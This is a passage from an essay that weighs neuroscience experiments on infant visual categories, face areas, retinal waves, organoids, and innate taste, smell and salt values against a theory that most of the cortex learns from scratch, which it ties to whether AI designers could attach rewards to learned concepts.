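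*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in babies who lay awake in a brain scanner. The researchers had usable data from 101 babies at about two months, 44 at about nine months, and 17 adults. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces because humans probably have specialised mechanisms for them.

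For every pair of pictures, the team measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were. If the cortex groups pictures by category, two cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a towel. The researchers found this effect even in the two-month-olds, and it remained after they statistically removed the effects of size, colour, elongation and compactness. The babies' cortex also separated animals from inanimate objects. The correlation between the measured similarities and those expected from a perfect separation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

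This is earlier than many psychologists would have expected, but the babies had already seen a great deal. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day spends about 1.7 million seconds awake in two months. At one new view per second, that would be more views than there are photographs in the standard training set for AlexNet, the network O'Doherty and colleagues used for comparison. (AlexNet goes through its 1.2 million photographs many times, but a baby's views are blurry and repetitive.)

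It is also unclear whether the babies had anything like concepts. The pictures included crabs, which few two-month-olds have seen. At every age, the cortex grouped rubber ducks with the animals, which suggests that it sorted by shape or texture rather than by whether something is alive. Removing the effects of four visual features still leaves many others, such as curvature. A cortex with good general-purpose visual features could separate crabs from towels without knowing anything about either.

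At all three ages, the activity resembled that of a trained AlexNet more than that of an untrained one. AlexNet shows that a system can learn such features from pictures, but the resemblance doesn't establish that the babies learned them, because evolution could have arrived at the same features and passed them on through compact rules. O'Doherty and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but suspect that experience alone may not explain what they found.

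Premature babies could help show whether categories come from seeing or appear on a fixed biological schedule. O'Doherty and colleagues counted every baby's age from the due date, and 29 of the 130 two-month-olds they scanned were premature. A baby born two months early would have had about four months of sight by the scan, twice as much as a baby born on time. The team plans to compare the two groups, which should be alike if the schedule is fixed, whereas the premature babies should be ahead if categories come from seeing. An advantage for the premature babies would be good evidence of learning, but finding none would be harder to interpret, since illness or time in intensive care may hold them back.

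### Maps before faces

In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) studied two much younger monkeys, aged 10 and 18 days. At that age, films produced hardly any measurable response in the visual cortex, so the researchers recorded the brain's spontaneous activity in the dark while the monkeys slept or sat quietly. Closely connected regions tend to become more and less active together. More than a year later, once the same monkeys could keep their eyes still, the researchers mapped their visual cortex in the usual way and compared the results with the earlier recordings.

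The newborns' spontaneous activity already distinguished all 16 visual areas tested. It also revealed a rough map of the visual field. Each point in the visual cortex responds most strongly to stimuli at a certain distance from the centre of gaze. Estimates of that distance from the newborns' activity differed from later measurements by an average of 2.2 degrees, on a map that covered the central 10 degrees. The details are uncertain because the study included only two monkeys and measured connections indirectly. But nerve fibres grow only about a millimetre a day, so the basic wiring must have begun to form before birth.

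The newborn monkeys had no face areas, which are patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. These appeared at around 200 days. But the place where the main patch would form already responded most to images at the centre of gaze. Arcaro and Livingstone think this helps explain the patch's position, because monkeys look directly at faces and so the cortex that handles the centre of gaze is the most exposed to them. On this account, the genome determines roughly where a face area will form without containing any description of a face.

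In another experiment published the same year, Arcaro, Livingstone and other colleagues raised a few monkeys that never saw a face, because their caretakers wore masks. These monkeys developed patches for other categories, such as hands, but not for faces. Since monkeys raised normally have no detectable face patches for the first six months, the deprived monkeys probably never formed them, rather than losing them through disuse. The scanner could still have missed scattered neurons that respond to faces.

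*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review of this research, notes that intensive experience with entirely unnatural images also produces specialised areas in consistent places. Evolution can't have prepared a template for those images, so a general map that experience fills in explains the results better than an innate face template that needs to see some faces before it starts working.

The deprived monkeys also create a problem for Byrnes. Unlike normal monkeys, they did not look at pictures of faces more than at other things. An innate face detector in the brainstem should have drawn their attention to the faces. But in 2008 Yoichi Sugita had reported that monkeys kept from seeing faces for at least six months preferred pictures of faces the first time they saw them. Until someone resolves this conflict, monkeys without face experience provide better evidence that face areas in the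 cortex depend on learning than that the brainstem starts that learning.

Because of the map, the genome could also, in principle, direct a nerve fibre to grow towards the area that usually comes to respond to faces and carry a signal from there to a reward circuit. This wiring would fail in a monkey that had never seen a face, as in Turner's example of a fixed circuit in people born blind, but it would work well in any species whose young nearly always see faces.

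### Sight in the auditory cortex

If experience shapes what each piece of cortex does, a piece should be able to serve a different function when it receives different input. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported a test of this in ferrets. In one half of each newborn ferret's brain, they cut the fibres that carry auditory signals to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the vacated part of the thalamus, so the auditory cortex on that side received visual signals.

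When the ferrets grew up, the researchers trained them to go to one side for a reward when they heard a sound and to the other when they saw a light. During training, the light appeared only where the normal half of the brain would process it. When the researchers then showed a light where the rewired half would process it, the ferrets went to the side for lights, so they apparently experienced the signal as something seen. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets no longer responded to lights in that part of their visual field. Sur's laboratory also found neurons in the rewired cortex that preferred edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, though they formed a less orderly map.

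Byrnes believes that all parts of the cortex run broadly the same learning algorithm. If so, he argues, they must learn their different functions, because he can't see how else a single algorithm could handle both vision and language. The ferret results support the idea of a shared algorithm, because cortex that normally handles sound was able to handle sight. But the untidy map suggests that the regions still differ in ways that matter.

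The experiment shows that input strongly influences what cortex does, but not that cortex starts out empty. A ferret's auditory cortex might contain an innate detector for its mother's call that went unused or was overwritten by new learning. Telling a light from a sound is also a modest achievement.

### Learning before the eyes open

A ferret's eyes stay closed for about a month after birth, but they are already sending signals. In many young mammals, neighbouring cells in the retina fire together in bursts that spread across it. These *retinal waves* need no light, and in monkeys and humans they probably happen in the womb.

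Retinal waves can train the brain through a simple rule that strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. Suppose a neuron starts with weak inputs from two neighbouring points on the retina and from a third point far away. A wave usually excites the two neighbours at nearly the same moment and reaches the distant point later, or not at all. The two neighbours therefore tend to activate the neuron together, and their connections grow stronger. The third connection weakens because it is usually active when the neuron is not. Waves can thus sharpen a rough map that chemical markers have laid down.

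An ability present at birth may therefore still be learned. Ten-day-old monkeys have a map of the visual field, but they have also had weeks or months of spontaneous activity that could have refined it. Arcaro and Livingstone expect that both chemical signals and activity play a part.

Learning before birth makes it even harder to say when a brain counts as initialised. One reader pointed out to Byrnes that neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, even in animals whose eyelids have been sewn shut. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that spreads across the retina before vision begins. The reader answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex, and that mice with abnormal waves have disordered visual responses and fail to follow moving stripes.

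Byrnes's question was a good one, because animals with closed eyes can still learn from waves of spontaneous activity. He suggests that these waves may act as fake sensory data for the learning algorithm. But if any order at birth might come from learning in the womb, finding it can't refute him. His opponents would have to rule out learning from spontaneous activity as well as from the senses.

Retinal waves also raise a more serious difficulty, because the genome can influence what the brain learns from them. In 2021 Ge and colleagues reported that, for a few days before a mouse opens its eyes, its retinal waves tend to travel in the direction the scene will appear to move when the mouse runs forward. When the researchers disrupted this tendency, neurons in the superior colliculus responded differently to the direction of motion. The colliculus belongs to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, so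 parts of that subsystem may also need some training before they work properly.

In theory, spontaneous activity could teach the cortex something more elaborate. In 2003 James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen built a model of the visual cortex and, before showing it any images, trained it on spontaneous patterns of three blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. The model then preferred faces, much as newborns do. Nobody has found such patterns in a real brain, and known retinal waves are far simpler. But if they exist, the cortex could learn from scratch, as Byrnes defines it, and still acquire a particular concept specified by the genome. With the help of a chemical map, the concept might even form in a predictable place.

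The genome-access argument therefore requires both that the cortex learns from scratch and that the genome has little control over what it learns first. The second condition probably holds for debt and most other concepts, which depend on details of the outside world. It is less certain for faces, movement and a few other things that a crude pattern could represent.

### Firing in order without any senses

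Brain organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, have no eyes, ears or body, so they get no sensory input at all. *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, preprint last revised January 2025) reports recordings from slices of human organoids placed on chips with 26,400 recording sites. The neurons fired in bursts that lasted a few tenths of a second. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the recorded neurons took part in every burst, and they tended to fire in the same order each time.

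Slices of cortex from newborn mice also produced such sequences, but flat cultures of cortical neurons did not. To make the cultures, researchers separate the neurons, which then reconnect without the tissue's normal structure. The structure that develops in an organoid therefore seems important for the sequences.

In the published version, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues conclude that the sequences come from a preconfigured architecture rather than from experience. UC Santa Cruz (2025) goes much further in its announcement, suggesting that the human brain comes with instructions for dealing with the world. The recordings don't support this, because a repeated firing order isn't knowledge unless it corresponds to something outside the brain, and an organoid has no way to use it.

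Built-in sequences of neural activity could still make learning easier. In young rats, some sequences appear in the hippocampus before the animal has explored beyond the nest, and similar ones occur later as it runs along a track. The brain may assign new places to sequences it already has. Byrnes can accept these sequences as built-in architecture.

The organoids also had months of spontaneous activity that could have shaped their connections. The researchers blocked excitatory signals with drugs, which stopped the bursts and the sequences, but only after the tissue had developed. To test whether the sequences need earlier activity, they would have to grow organoids with their signals blocked, remove the drugs and check whether the first bursts already followed a consistent order.

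### Chicks and networks with the same view

Even if experience shapes the cortex, general-purpose learning might be too slow to explain what young animals can do. Chicks are a good test case because researchers can control everything they see from the moment they hatch. Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. In their second week, the chicks could often recognise it from new angles. That seems like a lot to learn from such limited views, and it might suggest that chicks hatch with knowledge of how objects work.

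In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested whether a learning algorithm could do the same given the same experience. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what an animal moving around in it would see. They then trained vision transformers, a type of neural network with few built-in assumptions about pictures, on these images without labels. The networks learned to treat images that came close together in time as similar, which is useful because an object usually looks much the same from one moment to the next.

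The networks were generic learners with no innate knowledge of objects, yet they solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. This removes the main reason to think that the chicks must have had such knowledge. But the chicks may have learned differently. The researchers trained the networks with a method that real neurons probably can't carry out exactly, and they needed labelled examples to read out which object a network had recognised. A chick gets no labels, though imprinting gives it a reason to approach the familiar object.

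Another result from the same laboratory distinguishes better between learning and innate knowledge. Samantha and Justin Wood raised some chicks with an object that moved smoothly and others with one whose appearance changed abruptly. The second group was worse at recognising the object from new angles. We would expect this if chicks learn by linking views they see close together in time, because abrupt changes remove the main clue they would use. A chick with built-in knowledge of how objects look from different angles should have done better.

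These experiments concern one fairly simple skill in a bird, which has no layered cortex like a mammal's. Researchers could apply the same method to a harder case, such as human babies' visual categories. They would train networks only on what babies see in their first two months, recorded with head cameras and blurred to match their eyesight. If no generic learner developed categories like those O'Doherty and colleagues found, innate knowledge would become more plausible, though the failure might also mean engineers hadn't yet found the right algorithm.

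### What would refute the world-model inference

A concept in the cortex would refute the inference, at least for that concept, if it survived the removal of all relevant activity, including retinal waves and the cortex's own bursts as well as signals from the outside world. The concept would have to be more specific than an edge or a position in the visual field, and the animal would have to be able to use it.

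Two experiments provide partial evidence of order in the brain before experience. In 2015 Hagihara and colleagues suppressed the activity of individual neurons in the visual cortex of young mice, and the neurons still came to prefer edges at particular angles. This order didn't depend on a neuron's own activity, but neighbouring neurons and the eyes stayed active, and an edge is far too simple to count as a concept. In 2024 Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert raised zebrafish under an anaesthetic that blocked neural activity while the brain formed. Soon after it wore off, the fish followed moving stripes much as normal fish do. However, this useful behaviour depends mainly on the midbrain and hindbrain, where Byrnes expects innate circuits.

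A decisive experiment would combine the strengths of both. Researchers would choose something that a young mammal responds to appropriately at first sight, and confirm that the response depends on a particular area of cortex. In other animals of the same species, they would silence the eyes, the visual thalamus and that area from before these connect until after the eyes would normally open. Then they would restore activity and show the animals the same thing. The concept would have to be innate if neurons in the area responded at once, the animals acted appropriately, and silencing the area again abolished the behaviour. One such concept might be among the small exceptions Byrnes allows. Several of them, or a single concept of another member of the species, would count much more strongly against his theory.

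A failure to respond would be much weaker evidence in his favour. Young neurons often need activity to survive and keep their connections, so long silence could destroy an innate concept. The researchers would have to show that the silenced cortex was still healthy, for instance by checking that the animals could later learn about new objects as quickly as other animals do.

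## Built-in taste and smell values in the cortex and amygdala

Taste experiments by a team led by Charles Zuker at Columbia University, together with later work on smell, provide the best anatomical evidence against Byrnes's claim that the cortex and much of the amygdala learn from scratch. Nobody has yet silenced a young mammal's senses and cortex from the start and then found a working concept there, but the taste experiments are a simpler version of that test.

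### Sweet and bitter in mice that had never tasted them

In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals* (2015), Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues studied the taste cortex of mice, which lies in a region called the insula. Sweet tastes activate one patch of this cortex, and bitter tastes activate another about 2 millimetres further back. The researchers used a virus to give the neurons in one patch a light-sensitive channel, so that a laser could switch them on.

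The researchers let each mouse explore two chambers and turned on the laser whenever the mouse was in one of them. After about a week, they tested the mice with the laser off. The 13 mice that had received light in the sweet patch preferred the chamber paired with the laser, and the 15 that had received it in the bitter patch avoided that chamber. Because the laser was off during the test, the mice must have learned to value or dislike the place itself. Activity in the taste cortex can therefore act as a reward or punishment.

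Thirsty mice nearly stopped licking a water spout when each lick triggered the laser and activated the bitter patch. Strong stimulation made some of them gape and try to clean their mouths, though they had tasted only water. Mice that weren't very thirsty licked much more when each lick activated the sweet patch.

None of this is a problem for Byrnes, because these mice had eaten ordinary food all their lives and their Thought Assessors could have learned that activity in the sweet patch comes before something good. The important experiment used mice that had never tasted sweet or bitter, because they lack TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to signal both. Such mice treat sugary and bitter liquids like water. Activating the bitter patch still made nine of them lick less, and activating the sweet patch made ten of them lick more.

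Nineteen mice and one kind of behaviour are a fairly narrow basis for a claim about the cortex. *The Insula and Taste Learning*, a review, suggests another explanation: stimulation in such experiments may also have activated nearby neurons that handle pleasure or signals from the internal organs. Mice that can't taste sweetness still come to prefer sugar water, apparently because of its calories. They have presumably felt ill at times too, so if the "bitter" patch partly represents nausea, these mice did have some relevant experience.

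Peng and colleagues had checked in normal mice whether the light resembled a taste. They trained eight mice to lick after tasting something bitter or slightly salty, and to hold back after something sweet. Mice like both sweet and slightly salty water, so they couldn't solve this task by judging how pleasant a liquid was. When the researchers gave them salty water and activated the sweet patch, the mice held back as if they had tasted sugar. In the matching test for bitter, mice had to lick for bitter and hold back for sweet and salty, so any unpleasant feeling might have prompted them to lick. The evidence that the light reproduces a taste is therefore stronger for sweet than for bitter.

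Byrnes could also appeal to spontaneous activity, as he does for vision. Removing TRPM5 blocks the signal on the tongue, but neurons further along the pathway can still fire without it. If the brainstem's sweet neurons sometimes fired spontaneously, they would activate the sweet patch and the innate liking for sweetness at the same time, and a Thought Assessor could learn the connection before the mouse had tasted anything. Researchers could test this by silencing those brainstem neurons in pups. Until someone does, the simplest explanation is that the connection doesn't need learning.

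### Knowing a taste without caring about it

Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, traced the fibres that leave the two patches to learn how activity in the cortex affects what a mouse wants. Fibres from the sweet patch ended mainly in the front of the basolateral amygdala, and those from the bitter patch mainly in the central amygdala. Using light to activate only the ends of the sweet fibres made 24 mice lick more, and activating the ends of the bitter fibres made 21 lick less. Mice also lost their liking for a sweet liquid while the bitter fibres were active.

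Wang and colleagues then silenced the amygdala. Stimulating the taste cortex no longer attracted or repelled the mice, and their reactions to real sweet and bitter liquids became much weaker. But the mice could still report which liquid they had tasted. In one test, they sampled a liquid at a central spout and went left or right to report what it was, and they identified sweet liquids as accurately after the silencing as before.

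This separation fits the value inference well. A mouse can know that something is sweet without wanting it, much as Byrnes thinks an AGI could understand kindness without being motivated by it. The connections themselves are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues used mice that could taste, so their amygdala might have learned the value of each patch, as Thought Assessors are supposed to. However, the earlier result in mice without TRPM5 makes learning an unlikely explanation.

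It also isn't clear how much an ordinary mouse's liking for sugar depends on the cortex. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* describes a second taste pathway that runs from the brainstem to the amygdala and hypothalamus without passing through the cortex. Silencing the amygdala blocks the signals that reach it by either route. Rats without a working forebrain still have innate reactions to taste, so these reactions don't require the cortex. Peng and colleagues found only that the cortex can trigger them. For smell, there is better evidence that part of the forebrain is necessary.

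### Fox odour and rose oil

Mice avoid trimethylthiazoline, a chemical in fox secretions, the first time they smell it. They approach 2-phenylethanol, a component of rose oil. Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, measured such reactions in a box with four quadrants, one of which contained an odour. If *P* is the percentage of time a mouse spent in that quadrant, then

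response index = (*P* − 25) / 0.25

An index of 0 means that the mouse ignored the odour, and −100 means that it never entered the quadrant containing it. In the first tests, fox odour scored −83, which means that mice spent about 4% of their time in that quadrant. Rose oil scored 49, or about 37% of their time. Most other odours scored close to zero.

Odour signals go from the nose to the olfactory bulb, and from there to several regions at once. One is the cortical amygdala, a part of the amygdala that resembles cortex. Another is the piriform cortex, the largest olfactory area. Root and colleagues silenced these routes one at a time with light:

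| What the light silenced | Odour | Mice | Index with the light on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres from the bulb to the cortical amygdala | Fox | 11 | −8 |
| Fibres from the bulb to the cortical amygdala | Rose | 6 | −8 |
| Neurons of the cortical amygdala | Fox | 5 | −15 |
| Fibres from the bulb to the piriform cortex | Fox | 8 | −67 |
| Fibres from the bulb to the olfactory tubercle | Fox | 7 | −61 |

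Without the light, the first two groups had scored −65 and 48, so losing the input to the cortical amygdala removed nearly all of both reactions. The last two rows are less conclusive because the piriform cortex and olfactory tubercle are large, and the light may not have reached enough of the fibres.

This contradicts a prediction Byrnes made from his theory. In *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023), he reasoned that an innate reaction to an odour needs a route from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem that avoids both the cortex and the amygdala. He searched the literature for such a route and found little written about one. Two papers reported direct connections from the bulb to the hypothalamus, and one of them probably concerned hunger. He later found a more promising candidate in the "necklace glomeruli", a little-studied part of the rodent bulb that receives signals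 about predators and pheromones. Any of these routes may exist, but if one of them were enough to make a mouse avoid fox odour, the 11 mice in the first row should have kept avoiding it.

Root and colleagues also tried to produce the reactions without an odour. They exposed mice to a smell, genetically tagged the cortical amygdala neurons that responded, and later activated those neurons whenever the mouse entered one quadrant. Mice avoided the quadrant if the tagged neurons had responded to fox odour (−49) and preferred it if the neurons had responded to rose oil (42). Activating neurons tagged with a neutral odour had no clear effect.

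The mice had to smell the fox odour for the tagging to work. During that exposure, the cortical amygdala could have learned to associate these neurons with something bad, using an innate signal from elsewhere in the brain. A follow-up, *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan and colleagues, 2026), largely rules this out. The researchers chose neurons by their position instead of by their response to an odour. Activating the front of the cortical amygdala made mice avoid a place, and activating the back attracted them. The front sends more fibres to the medial amygdala, and the back sends more to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. The first pathway contributes to avoidance and the second to attraction.

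But when Howe and colleagues recorded 345 neurons in 13 mice, neurons at the front were no more likely to respond to unpleasant odours than neurons at the back. A computer program could use the activity of the whole population to tell which of six odours a mouse was smelling, but it confused two unpleasant odours no more often than it confused a pleasant odour with an unpleasant one. The Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* describes a similar result from an earlier comparison, in which the cortical amygdala and piriform cortex encoded odours in much the same way.

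There is good evidence that the cortical amygdala produces innate reactions to odours, but nobody yet knows how fox odour activates the pathway for avoidance more than the pathway for attraction. The mice in the recordings had their heads fixed in place and showed no reactions that matched the odours' value, so the circuit may behave differently when a mouse can escape. A small number of unrecorded neurons might also matter.

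### What a labelled line can explain

Byrnes has a sensible reply to this. Sweetness arrives on a labelled line, and the genome can use chemical markers to guide each stage of that line from the tongue to the brainstem, thalamus and cortex. A neuron in the sweet patch represents sweetness because of where its input comes from, so the genome doesn't need a way to find the concept in a learned model. The same markers could guide fibres from that patch to the right part of the amygdala.

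Some direct evidence supports such markers. In *Satb2 neurons in the parabrachial nucleus mediate taste perception*, researchers activated brainstem neurons that express the gene *Satb2*, and mice drank more water and more of a sweet liquid but no more of a bitter one. However, the labelling is imperfect, as *Recognizing Taste* (2019) notes that some taste neurons respond to a single taste and others to several.

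Smell is more complicated, because one odour can activate as many as 100 glomeruli. Even so, each glomerulus serves one kind of receptor, as in flies, and sits in roughly the same place in every mouse. The genome could give each kind a fixed weight and add up the results:

*v* = *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *g* is the activity of each kind of glomerulus, *a* is its inherited weight and *v* is the innate value of the odour. This is nearly the formula for a Thought Assessor, which uses *c*, the activity in the learning cortex, instead of *g*. Evolution can set the weights for *g* because each element means the same thing in every mouse, whereas an element of *c* can mean something different in each animal, so its weight has to be learned. Mice have around a thousand kinds of odour receptor. If each weight could only be positive, negative or zero, storing all the weights would take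 about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes.

The real circuit is unlikely to be this simple, given what Howe and colleagues found, but the anatomy does provide fixed inputs. In *Distinct Representations of Olfactory Information in Different Cortical Centers*, Sosulski, Lissitsyna and colleagues (2011) traced fibres from individual glomeruli in mice. Fibres from the same glomerulus reached similar patches of the cortical amygdala in different mice, but spread through the piriform cortex with no apparent order. The fly's lateral horn and mushroom body differ in much the same way.

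A mouse's fear of foxes also seems to consist of several simpler reactions, none of which requires a concept of a fox. *Developmental regulation of olfactory circuit formation in mice* reports that when researchers activated a single kind of glomerulus that responds to fox odour, mice froze but didn't move away. Mice without the corresponding receptor froze less at the odour but still avoided it. The stress response may involve another region. *A specific area of olfactory cortex involved in stress hormone responses* (Kondoh, Lu and colleagues, 2016) links the hormone surge after predator odours to one small area of olfactory cortex.

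The labelled-line reply therefore defends conclusion B, that designers can't point in advance to a goal that exists only as a learned concept. A programmer can easily attach a reward to a robot's battery sensor, because she knows which wire carries the signal before the robot has learned anything. The innate liking of mice for sweetness is no evidence that she could do the same for a learned concept such as "act ethically".

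The reply doesn't successfully defend Byrnes's claim about anatomy. Avoiding a fox on first meeting one is a very useful output, and it requires the cortical amygdala, so that region doesn't learn from scratch. The taste cortex doesn't seem to either, though the evidence there comes from artificial stimulation.

These regions are small, so Byrnes could still be right about more than 90% of the brain. The taste result weakens one of his reasons more than it weakens his percentages. In the 2023 essay, he argued that sending a signal through any part of the cortex would scramble it too much for an innate circuit to use. But the sweet signal passes through the taste cortex and still has the right effect downstream. If such a pathway evolved once, others may have evolved elsewhere in the cortex.

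The evidence would better fit a narrower claim, that the cortex can have innate values only for signals that arrive on labelled lines. If so, more examples would most likely be found in pain, temperature and gentle touch. An innate value for a particular visual object, in the cortex of an animal that had never seen anything, would be evidence against even this narrower claim.

Innate values can also change with experience. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior* reports that mice can learn to respond differently to an odour with an innate value, and that this depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the cortex. This resembles evolutionary pretraining on a very small scale. People may differ from mice, and *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* notes that the function of the human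 cortical amygdala is still unclear.

### Moving the boundary

Byrnes could respond to the smell experiments by reclassifying the cortical amygdala as part of the Steering Subsystem. But if he reclassifies every region that turns out to have an innate function, his claim about the remaining regions becomes true by definition, and no experiment can count against it.

He has openly reclassified brain regions before. In 2024 he took the pallidum and thalamus off his list of regions that learn from scratch, which lowered his estimate of how much of the brain does so from 96% to "more than 90%". In the 2023 essay he gave a 60% chance that he would reassign the medial amygdala if he studied it further. He also allows for minor exceptions.

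Correcting the map is reasonable, and each correction has made Byrnes's claim a little weaker, as it should. But reassigning the medial amygdala wouldn't be enough here, because Root and colleagues interrupted the signal in the cortical amygdala. Byrnes has also suggested that some regions may begin as simple relays, which pass on their input unchanged until learning modifies them. Some of these circuits may well work this way, but a relay that passes on a useful signal from the first day doesn't learn from scratch in his sense, because its output is already useful.

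To avoid circularity, he would need rules for assigning regions that don't depend on whether a region works before experience, because not working before experience is almost the definition of learning from scratch. Cell types and wiring are good candidates, since researchers can measure both without knowing what the region does. A region would go to the Steering Subsystem if it has many cell types of its own and its detailed connections repeat from one animal to the next. It would go to the Learning Subsystem if it shares most of its cell types with its neighbours and its detailed connections vary between animals. Researchers could then test the finished map by checking which regions work before experience.

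By these rules, the cortical amygdala probably belongs in the Steering Subsystem, and Byrnes could move it there without making an ad hoc exception. Its inputs from the olfactory bulb are similar in every mouse, and Howe and colleagues found excitatory cell types that are specific to its front and back. The piriform cortex, with its scattered inputs, would stay in the Learning Subsystem, and so far nobody has shown that avoiding fox odour depends on it.

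The taste cortex is harder to classify. Neighbouring areas of cortex share most of their cell types, so the first rule would probably leave the sweet and bitter patches in the Learning Subsystem. The patches lie in about the same place in every mouse, but so does the map of the visual field, and that alone doesn't give the visual cortex innate values. If the rules keep the taste cortex in the Learning Subsystem, Byrnes would have to count it as a counterexample. He would have a principled reason to move the two patches if they turned out to have cell types found nowhere else in the cortex.

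Someone would also have to decide how similar two animals' wiring must be, how many exceptions are too many, and what to do when the rules conflict. Byrnes might say, for example, that innate functions would refute his view if they were found in more than 1% of the cortex or in any area that doesn't receive a labelled line. Choosing the figure before the next experiment matters more than its exact value.

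### A value on something no sensor can detect

Suppose that animals innately disliked an abstract category that no receptor or simple detector could pick out. If the responsible circuit were in the cortex, the genome would have attached a value to a concept there. If the circuit were instead classified as part of the Steering Subsystem, that subsystem would contain the concept. Either way, evolution would have done something that the genome-access argument rules out, and designers might be able to copy the method.

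Theft is a possible example. Two films could end with identical scenes of a monkey picking up a piece of fruit and eating it. If another monkey had gathered the fruit earlier in one film, and the fruit had fallen from a tree in the other, only that history would make the first scene a theft.

Testing for an innate dislike of theft would be difficult, because an animal with no experience might not have the concept, and an animal with ordinary experience might have learned the dislike. Researchers would have to let young monkeys learn the difference between stealing fruit and picking up fallen fruit from films, while ensuring that neither event was followed more often than the other by food, pain, an angry cry or a fight. They would then check that the monkeys could tell the events apart, and let them choose between a thief and a monkey that had only picked up fallen fruit. They would also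 train simple detectors on the films to check whether some giveaway movement distinguished the thefts. If nearly all the monkeys avoided the thief on their first choice, the value could hardly have come from learning or from a labelled line.

The nearest thing to such a finding comes from human babies. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that six- and ten-month-old babies preferred a wooden shape that had helped another shape up a hill over one that had pushed it down. The preference doesn't seem to be reliable, because babies chose the helper only about half the time when a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment together. Even a reliable preference could be learned, since people have already been helping babies of that age for months.

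## Rats that want salt for the first time

Salt is an easier case than theft, because receptors on the tongue detect it. But its value isn't fixed. An animal short of sodium will eagerly drink salt water that would normally disgust it. Suppose a rat has learned that a certain object always comes before a disgustingly salty taste, and then runs short of sodium for the first time in its life. The rat should keep away from the object if its brain has stored only how bad the object is. But if its brain has stored what the object leads to, an innate circuit could give that outcome a new value at once.

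### The lever that came before salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested this on 12 female rats. They fitted each rat with a tube into its mouth, because rats rarely drink very salty water by choice. Occasionally a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

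After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever and mostly ignored the third lever.

The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone-like drug, which together imitate the brain's signals of severe sodium shortage. The next day they showed the levers without delivering any liquid, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good.

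The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them restless or more interested in levers generally. More than 80% of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws while the salt lever was out, as rats do when they taste something sweet.

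The rats tasted the salt again only after this, and they showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever. This second reversal is also evidence against a value learned from experience, which should have stayed high because the rats' most recent salt from the lever had been pleasant. While they recovered, they could drink a weaker salt solution in their home cages and might have noticed it tasting worse, but the lever was not involved.

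Sodium shortage might have made the rats less wary of every unpleasant signal, although that wouldn't easily explain why they nibbled the lever. A control lever that came before something disgusting but not salty, such as bitter quinine, would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Activity in the brain

*Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) had already reported a similar change in the brain. The experiment used tones instead of levers and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. While the rats had enough sodium, only the tone that signaled sugar made these neurons fire strongly. Once the rats were short of sodium, the tone that signaled salt made the neurons fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone did, before the rats had tasted salt again. The responses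 to the sugar tone and to a meaningless tone did not increase. A rat can't walk up to a tone, so the neurons were probably responding to the tone's value rather than to the rat's approach, as *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) points out.

Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity, in 21 other rats. In the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons sit, Fos was highest in rats that were short of sodium and also saw the salt lever. The paper's summary also lists the orbitofrontal cortex, but the increase there could have been chance (*p* = 0.11).

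Fos shows which regions were active but not whether the rats needed them. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the responses of dopamine neurons to salt depended on the rat's sodium balance, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. Dopamine there may still affect how strongly a learned signal attracts a rat, which is different from drinking salt water that is already available.

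### Why one stored value fails

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the brain keeps a single number for each signal, a *cached value*, and corrects it after each outcome:

*V* ← *V* + *η* (*r* − *V*)

Suppose the disgusting taste has a reward *r* of −1 and the learning rate *η* is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's value *V* is about −0.995. The injections change the rat's body but not *V*, so the rat should retreat the next time the lever appears.

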